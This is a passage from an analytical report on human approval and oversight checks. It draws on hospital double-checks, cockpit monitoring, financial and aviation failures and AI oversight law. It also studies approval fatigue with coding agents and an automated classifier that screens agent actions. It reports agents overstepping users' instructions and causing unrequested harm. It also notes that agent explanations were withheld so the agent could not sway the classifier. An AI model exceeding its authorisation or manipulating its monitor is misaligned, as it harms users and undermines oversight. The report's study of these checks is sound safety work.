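Such results depend heavily on how the hospital counts errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications after single checks and 2.12 after double checks. The Sydney observers found more than 200 times as many errors. Different definitions probably explain part of that gap. But a hospital that counts only the errors its staff notice and report could easily miss an increase, just as the Air Force's nuclear incident counts omit violations that nobody noticed.

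### Pilots who did not speak up

In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors and is supposed to challenge mistakes. The NTSB's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and identifies 302 errors. In 31 of the 37 accidents, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. Investigators had cited 90% of these unchallenged errors as causes or contributing factors.

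The error that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to make a necessary decision, such as abandoning a bad landing approach. An omission is hard to challenge because no particular event prompts an objection. Permission requests from AI agents have the same weakness, since an agent doesn't ask before failing to do something.

The 84% is a share of 37 accidents, so it does not measure how often monitoring fails. The NTSB started with 293 accidents, kept the 75 that had received a major investigation, and then kept the 37 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. Flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain listened do not appear in accident files. Even if first officers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the one they missed could cause a crash, and investigators would record a failure to monitor.

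The circumstances of the accidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. Of the 15 accidents with information on this point, 11 happened on the first day that the captain and first officer flew together. If half of all flights had newly paired crews, chance alone would produce at least 11 out of 15 about 6% of the time, so this may be only weak evidence against rotating approvers too often.

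Monitoring pilots sometimes fail to catch errors in time because they are too busy with other duties. Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues found this in 35 of the 107 pilot incident reports they studied for *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*. In 13 of those 35, the pilot was looking down at work such as paperwork or programming the flight computer. The paper also cites an ICAO review of 24 accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. In half of them, the crew had failed to monitor properly.

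### Clicking "approve" on a coding agent

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes the resulting approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks.

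A plan gives the user more to judge than a raw command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, which may not reveal what the command does. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

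Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a safety check. Common reasons for interrupting included the agent being slow and the user having already received enough help.

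Independent researchers have also found signs of declining scrutiny. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 30.1% of proposals in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Meanwhile, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

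The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they check permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, so they may be saving their attention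 for the requests that matter.

### What an approval rate cannot show

Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. The first rejects all ten, plus 20 harmless ones. The second approves all ten dangerous requests and rejects 30 harmless ones because they would take too long. Both developers approve 97% of requests, but the first has a miss rate of zero and the second 100%.

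A careful user with a good agent would be expected to approve most requests. An approval rate of 97%, for example, would be evidence of carelessness only if more than 3% of the requests were known to be bad. Logs don't show how many requests were bad, and they record when a person clicked but not what the person read. Hospital records have the same limitation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* warns that a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive.

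The detection rate, the share of planted or known bad requests that the checker stops, would settle the question. Testers also need to count the good requests that the checker refuses, because a checker who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses both good and bad requests in a study of 80 volunteers who approve or deny an agent's actions.

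Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

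People stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were unusually hard for people too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Anthropic ran the test on its own product and benefits commercially if customers let its agent work longer. Even so, real users would have to be several times as careful as these testers to match the classifier.

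An independent experiment found better detection, but in easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, and the other 11 were required by it. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed the overreaching ones 40% of the time and the required ones 94% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each request.

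Some of the overreach was fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Most people allowed that call, and excluding it lowers the share of overreaching actions they allowed to 32%. But about a third also let the agent read their private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan had another group write standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the overreaching actions then came to them for approval, they allowed two thirds. Yan assigned some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the first group is weaker than in a fully randomised trial. The result still gives little support to the idea that people will be stricter because they wrote the rules.

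A company needs many planted requests to test its approvers. An approver who catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 catches in a row. The company can pool results across approvers to reach such numbers, but the average may hide one person who approves everything.

### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

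Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from users. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a classifier in March as an optional preview, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Routine actions such as reading files go ahead without review, and the classifier judges the riskier ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user for approval.

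The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also found that including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching actions the user had not authorised.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In those misses, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that the switch is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

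Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Like an accident file, a sample of flagged sessions also leaves out most of the cases in which the check worked.

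### How the three kinds of checking differ

| | Hospital double check | Monitoring pilot | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of checking | About 1,250 required checks a day in the Sydney hospital | Continuous during the flight | Dozens or hundreds of requests a day per developer |
| How common errors are | About 72 per 100 doses, counting any departure from the rules | Major accidents are very rare, but nobody counted the smaller errors on ordinary flights | Unknown, but probably a small share of requests |
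| What the checker works from | The drug and the chart, usually after a hint from the colleague | The instruments and the other pilot's actions | Often a single command that the agent wrote |

Errors were common in the Sydney hospital, so rarity can't explain the weak results there. Priming is a more likely cause, along with mistakes that both nurses regarded as normal practice. The coding agent's user has a harder job because dangerous requests are rare and the prompt makes it easy to confirm a command without working out what it should be.

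Designers could make the most important approvals more like an independent check. For example, before an agent deletes a customer database, the approver could use the original request to enter the name of the database to be deleted, and only then see the agent's command. The software would refuse the deletion if the name did not match the command. Independent checks took the nurses in the 2026 trial about five extra minutes for each set of medications. At that rate, three such approvals a day would take a developer 15 minutes, but a hundred would take more than eight hours.

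## What investigations of failures found

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what each person saw, said and believed, while approval logs record when somebody clicked. In each of the seven cases here, an organisation had a safeguard that looked adequate on paper. Official inquiries usually found several causes, but one missing condition explains much of why each safeguard failed.

### Barings: a trader who kept his own records

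Nick Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. His authorised job was arbitrage, profiting from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. He secretly bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and hid the losses in accounts that his managers did not examine.

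Britain's finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, summarized the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) for Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Leeson's cumulative losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995. Closing his remaining positions raised the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

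In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not act. The group's recorded capital at the end of that year was about £350 million, so it might have survived the losses up to then. Giving the back office to somebody else in the autumn would probably have saved the bank.

Barings' London office had another chance to catch Leeson, because he needed its money to cover his losses. It sent the money without independently checking his requests or reconciling them with known trades. Managers seem to have believed they were lending to clients, yet they never asked why the bank had apparently lent more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. The Independent put the total sent to Singapore at £760 million.

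Leeson's reported profits made him hard to question. At one point managers credited his arbitrage with more than 60% of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business. The draft accounts for 1994 set aside £102 million for staff bonuses, and people who expect a bonus from a colleague's profits have little reason to look for errors in them. The inquiry, however, blamed confusion and failed controls, not collusion. Managers were unclear about who supervised Leeson, and nobody accepted responsibility for his activities throughout 1994.

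Leeson declined to cooperate with the inquiry, and legal obstacles in Singapore kept investigators from seeing some documents, so they could not establish whether he had acted alone. They still had enough evidence to conclude that separating duties is fundamental to any control system. An AI agent that makes payments and also writes the records a company uses to check them would have the same opportunity as Leeson to hide its mistakes.

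### Citibank: three approvals of the same misunderstanding

Unlike Barings, Citibank separated the maker of a payment from its checker, and it required a third person to approve the payment. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent about $894 million of its own money, according to the legal research site Midpage's summary of the appeal.

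Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, described the events in a February 2021 opinion. Some of Revlon's lenders were exchanging their share of its loan for a new one. The easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank.

A contractor in India entered the payment as maker. A second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval with a note that the principal was going to the wash account. All three thought that entering the wash account in a field labelled "principal" was enough. The software's manual said that users also had to fill in the "front" and "fund" fields, and nobody had done so.

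The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The staff expected to send interest to the lenders, so the warning did not surprise them.

This was a common-cause failure. The three approvers shared the same mistaken belief about how the software worked, and a fourth person with that belief would have approved the payment too. They had no clear view of what their approval would do. A screen showing the total leaving the bank would have displayed about 115 times the intended amount. The software could also reject any payment that differs from an amount the approver has typed in beforehand.

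Staff discovered the error during reconciliation the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders returned about $385 million and kept roughly $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, under a doctrine that protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) points out that courts had historically applied this doctrine to debts that were already due, whereas Revlon's loan had three years left. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, after the bank had spent two years in court.

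### Knight Capital: the eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it updated the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, described what went wrong in its administrative order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

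The update was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

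From 27 July a technician installed the new code on a few servers at a time but missed one of the eight. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

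After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to fill customer purchases and sales that were already complete. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The company lost more than $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

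The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server. That is plausible, but a second technician following the same incomplete list might also have missed it. A short program comparing the code on all eight servers would have been more reliable.

A human checker had several days to review the installation but almost no chance to intervene once trading began. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy, and Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At a steady rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, exceeding the account's limit within the first second.

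A company that uses fast AI agents would likewise need people to review changes beforehand and an automatic limit to stop a running agent. The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Somebody needs the authority to disconnect it before the cause is known.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

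### Arup: a meeting with one real participant

In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message requesting a secret transaction. The message appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but set his doubts aside after a video call.

The supposed finance chief had invited the employee to a meeting with four to six staff, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person (police quoted by Kong, in *Everyone looked real*). Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the firm had lost about HK$200 million, or $25.6 million (Hong Kong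 Free Press (2024)).

The fraud was simpler than early reports suggested. In *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary said police believed the criminals had made the video in advance from public recordings, so the employee had no real interaction with anyone on the call. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

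One group of criminals controlled every face on the screen, so a meeting with six apparent colleagues was no better evidence that the transaction was genuine than the original message. Their agreement would have been good evidence if they had been real colleagues who had each examined the transaction separately. The criminals also did not need skilful arguments like those AI systems produced in the persuasion trials, because the presence of familiar people was enough.

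Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems. After the fraud, he tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, which took about 45 minutes and produced a result that was not very convincing.

The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller with questions and to verify requests for money with a phone call. Asking the caller to turn their head would probably have exposed a recording, but it gives less protection as live deepfakes improve. A phone call is more reliable if the number comes from the company's own directory. Better still, the payment system could release money only after a second employee approves the payment through their own account, so that apparent agreement in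 a meeting would not be enough.

Arup's case has had less public scrutiny than the others because the evidence comes from police statements and the company instead of a full investigation report. In its account, the government mentions only one employee who authorised the transfers and does not say whether Arup's rules required a second person to approve them. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so checking with the real head office after the first one could have prevented most of the loss.

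### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby traffic and issues instructions to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, records the sequence of events to the second.

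| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The systems warn both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The systems tell the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev starts to descend |
| 33 | A co-pilot in the Tupolev points out that the system says to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
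| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | The system tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller in Zurich was alone. His colleague had gone to rest at about 11:15 p.m. local time, a practice the air traffic company had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies, and a delayed airliner approaching another airport took up much of his attention. Maintenance work had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual warning of conflicts on his radar. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

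The Tupolev had five people in its cockpit, so it was not short of people. The co-pilot who questioned the descent was right, but he had no official role on the flight and was sitting behind the others. Nobody mentioned that the collision-avoidance system should take priority. The wording of the aircraft's operations manual implied the opposite by giving air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

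The crew needed to know in advance which instruction to follow. International guidance addressed this, but not prominently. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments dated eight weeks after the accident, quotes training material from 1997 instructing pilots to follow the system if a controller contradicted it. Other rules described the system only as helping the pilot in command choose the best course of action. The BFU found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory.

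ICAO had an earlier warning in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan and some people on board were injured. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), in both events a controller's instruction conflicted with the collision avoidance system's advice, and a crew manoeuvred against that advice.

In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system's instructions immediately, even if a controller tells them to do something else (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). The procedures make an exception when compliance would endanger the aircraft, but they forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the system's instruction. The BFU separately recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

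The new rule takes a choice away from the pilot in command, for good reasons. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If one crew disobeys, both aircraft lose much of their protection. A controller may not know what the systems have advised. The systems also give that advice only 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, which leaves no time for discussion.

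The rule requires deference to a machine only on whether to go up or down, and warnings about a stall or the ground take precedence. It therefore gives little support to a general policy of following AI advice, but it is a good reason to decide beforehand what happens when two safeguards disagree. For example, if an automatic monitor stops an AI agent's payment and a tired employee wants to release it, the employee should already know whether they are allowed to.

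### Germanwings: a captain outside his own cockpit

At about 10:30 a.m. on 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit as the aircraft cruised at 38,000 feet towards Düsseldorf. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found in their 2016 final report that less than 30 seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. About four minutes after leaving, the captain buzzed to be let in. The co-pilot did not let him in, although people outside knocked and later struck the door hard. At 10:41 the aircraft flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

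After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. Crew members could enter with an emergency code if both pilots were incapacitated, but someone in the cockpit could block the code in case a hijacker had forced a crew member to reveal it. The captain still had final authority over the flight, but he could not exercise it from outside the cockpit.

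Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that European airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In practice, a flight attendant entered when a pilot left, as was already common on US airlines. In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice at its airlines in 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer and that the swaps kept the cockpit door open longer.

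Both positions are reasonable. A flight attendant might have opened the door for the captain, or the co-pilot might have been less willing to act in front of someone. But most flight attendants are not trained to notice a wrong altitude setting, so they would not meet the U.S. Air Force's standard for a two-person team. The rule also lets many more people into the cockpit, any of whom could be dangerous, which is Sagan's point about extra guards. Deliberate crashes are so rare that airlines cannot tell from experience which effect is larger.

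Most of the BEA's recommendations were about pilots' health instead. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot two weeks before the crash, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline. In 2018 the European Union adopted rules requiring airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to a support programme. Such screening resembles the Personnel Reliability Program for nuclear crews and is meant to prevent situations where a second person would have to intervene.

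The proposal to let one pilot rest during the cruise would make the Germanwings situation more common, because a pilot would be alone in the cockpit for hours instead of minutes.

### The 737 MAX: authority over an unknown system

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. A US House committee described this history in a September 2020 report.

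On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in 2019 that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, one of nine contributing factors it listed, had made it harder for the crew to respond.

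Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within a few seconds. But according to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

Pilots who did not know about MCAS could still prevent a crash. The night before the accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface and landed safely.

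After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines what the fault would look like and reminded pilots to use those switches. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX therefore had some warning when the same kind of fault occurred on 10 March 2019. They switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup hand wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The NTSB later objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to control the aircraft's speed.

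That criticism may be fair, but it does not weaken the case for telling pilots about the software. The Lion Air crew had final legal authority over a system Boeing had not told them about. Blaming them for the crash would make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Pilots must also train in a simulator for a malfunction. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without pilot input.

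At Überlingen the Tupolev's crew should have followed the automated instructions, while the 737 MAX crews needed to override their automation. The pilots could have known what to do only if they had already learned what each system did, which sensors it relied on and how it could fail. A person with final authority over an AI agent needs the same information, including a full list of the actions the agent can take without approval. They also need an off switch that has been tested under realistic conditions, since the Ethiopian crew's switches worked but left them unable to control the aircraft.

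### Why known failures do not give a failure rate

These seven cases cannot show how often the safeguards fail, because calculating a rate requires knowing how many dangerous errors each safeguard faced, including those it stopped. Citibank's three-person approval would have a miss rate of 0.1% if it had stopped 999 serious errors before the Revlon payment, but 50% if it had stopped only one, and the lawsuit would look the same either way.

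The same conditions were also missing on many days when nothing went wrong. Controllers in Zurich had worked alone at night for years before the collision. A company with one of these weaknesses can therefore go years without a disaster, and it may mistake those years for evidence that its controls work.

Successes and small failures often remain hidden too. ICAO credits collision-avoidance systems with improving safety in many real events, few of which made the news. Hong Kong's police recorded only three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and May 2024, but Greig believes such frauds are more common than people realise. Companies may prefer not to report them.

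For the same reason, we cannot tell from four financial cases and three aviation cases whether two-person control is more reliable than final authority. The cases are better evidence of how safeguards can fail, because one well-documented example proves that a kind of failure is possible. Investigators also know the outcome when they choose a remedy, and a remedy for one disaster can contribute to another, as the cockpit door did.

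Authorities or companies adopted, ordered or recommended every remedy in the table except the one for Citibank, which is a suggestion based on the court's findings.

| Case | Nominal safeguard | Missing condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | Audits and London's control over funding | Somebody independent of the trader to record and settle his trades | Separate trading from settlement and act promptly on audit warnings |
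| Citibank, 2020 | Approval by three people | A clear view of what the approval would do | Show the total leaving the bank and block it if it differs from the expected amount |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff who monitored trading positions | A second review of the software installation | Independent review of installation procedures and of automatic trading limits |
| Arup, 2024 | Apparent confirmation by senior colleagues on video | Proof that the colleagues were real and separate people | Confirm requests for money with a phone call |
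| Überlingen, 2002 | A controller and a collision-avoidance system | A clear rule on which instruction takes priority | Pilots follow the system, and at least two controllers stay on duty |
| Germanwings, 2015 | Two pilots and a locked cockpit door | A second person able to intervene | Two people in the cockpit (relaxed in 2016), then psychological assessment and support for pilots |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The pilot's final authority | Knowledge of the system and enough time to counter it | Redesigned software, simulator training and disclosure to the regulator |

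## AI laws and policies that use these designs

Lawmakers and AI developers already use some of these designs in rules for AI. The European Union will require two people to confirm certain biometric matches, nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of their weapons, and some AI companies require two employees to approve access to their models. Most of these rules specify who must take part but omit some of the conditions that would make that person's decision effective.

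### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text reproduced by the compliance software vendor Bluenote Logic. The article does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be.

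This is two-person control, and it comes closer to the U.S. Air Force's standard than most AI rules do because it requires both people to be competent. However, the Act sets no maximum miss rate. The word "separately" suggests independence, but the Act doesn't require the two people to use different evidence. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble adds that one of them may be the system's operator and that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

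Both people may therefore look at the same two photographs. Software that searches millions of faces returns the closest matches, so if the right person isn't in the database, the top result may be a lookalike whom almost anyone would mistake for that person.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry security video. A security contractor had also picked him out of a photo line-up, but she had not seen the theft, only the same video. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Police now need separate evidence, beyond a second look at the same pictures.

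The EU rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies wherever EU or national law considers two verifications disproportionate. These are some of the main uses of remote identification, and a mistaken match in them can put somebody in jail, while one in a shop may only get a customer thrown out. The exception can cover whole fields of government work, but the best argument for it, that police looking for an armed attacker may have no second trained officer available, would only justify an exception for emergencies.

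The rule does not apply yet. The EU originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics among these systems. Under a separate transition clause, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply if they are already in use before the new rules start, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

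### Human-in-command

The EU borrowed the idea of final authority earlier, in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that its expert group published in 2019. The guidelines describe three kinds of oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought often impossible or undesirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop** means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation.
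- **Human-in-command** means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use it at all.

Human-in-command is a different role from pilot in command, despite the similar name. A pilot in command is a named person on board who is responsible for one flight. The guidelines don't assign their role to a particular person, and their description could also describe an airline's board as well as its captains. They were also voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring them.

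The concept is still useful because it covers a decision that approval rules don't. A bank employee who approves an agent's payments one by one doesn't get to decide whether the bank should let an agent prepare payments at all. Somebody should have to make that decision, and make it again when the agent's miss rate or workload changes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation and stop it safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for these people to make each decision.

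Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In Skitka's experiments, training about the bias helped only somewhat, which suggests that awareness is a weak protection.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the U.S. Congress made it national policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These safeguards cover the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

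A positive action is something a person must do for the launch to go ahead. The phrase would rule out a system that launches unless somebody cancels in time. The two officers who turn their keys in a Minuteman launch centre meet this standard, but so would one officer pressing one button, because the section does not require two people. The section also creates no inspections or penalties.

Section 1638 covers the execution of a decision but not the advice that leads to it. Other official statements differ on this point. The quotations in the table come from the UN resolution and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

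| Text | What humans should control | Covers what informs the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638, 2025 defence act | "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Not explicitly |
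| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "command, control and communications systems" | Yes |
| US report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

The US–China statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was important because two rivals agreed on a principle. But a president could order a launch because of an AI system's false warning without violating that principle, as long as people made the decision and carried it out.

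Even the broader wording gives little protection without a definition. An officer who reads the AI system's summary aloud to the president is a human "in the loop" for informing the decision. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and were not discussing any as of July 2026. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. Russia is right about the missing definition, though the objection also suits its preference for regulating itself.

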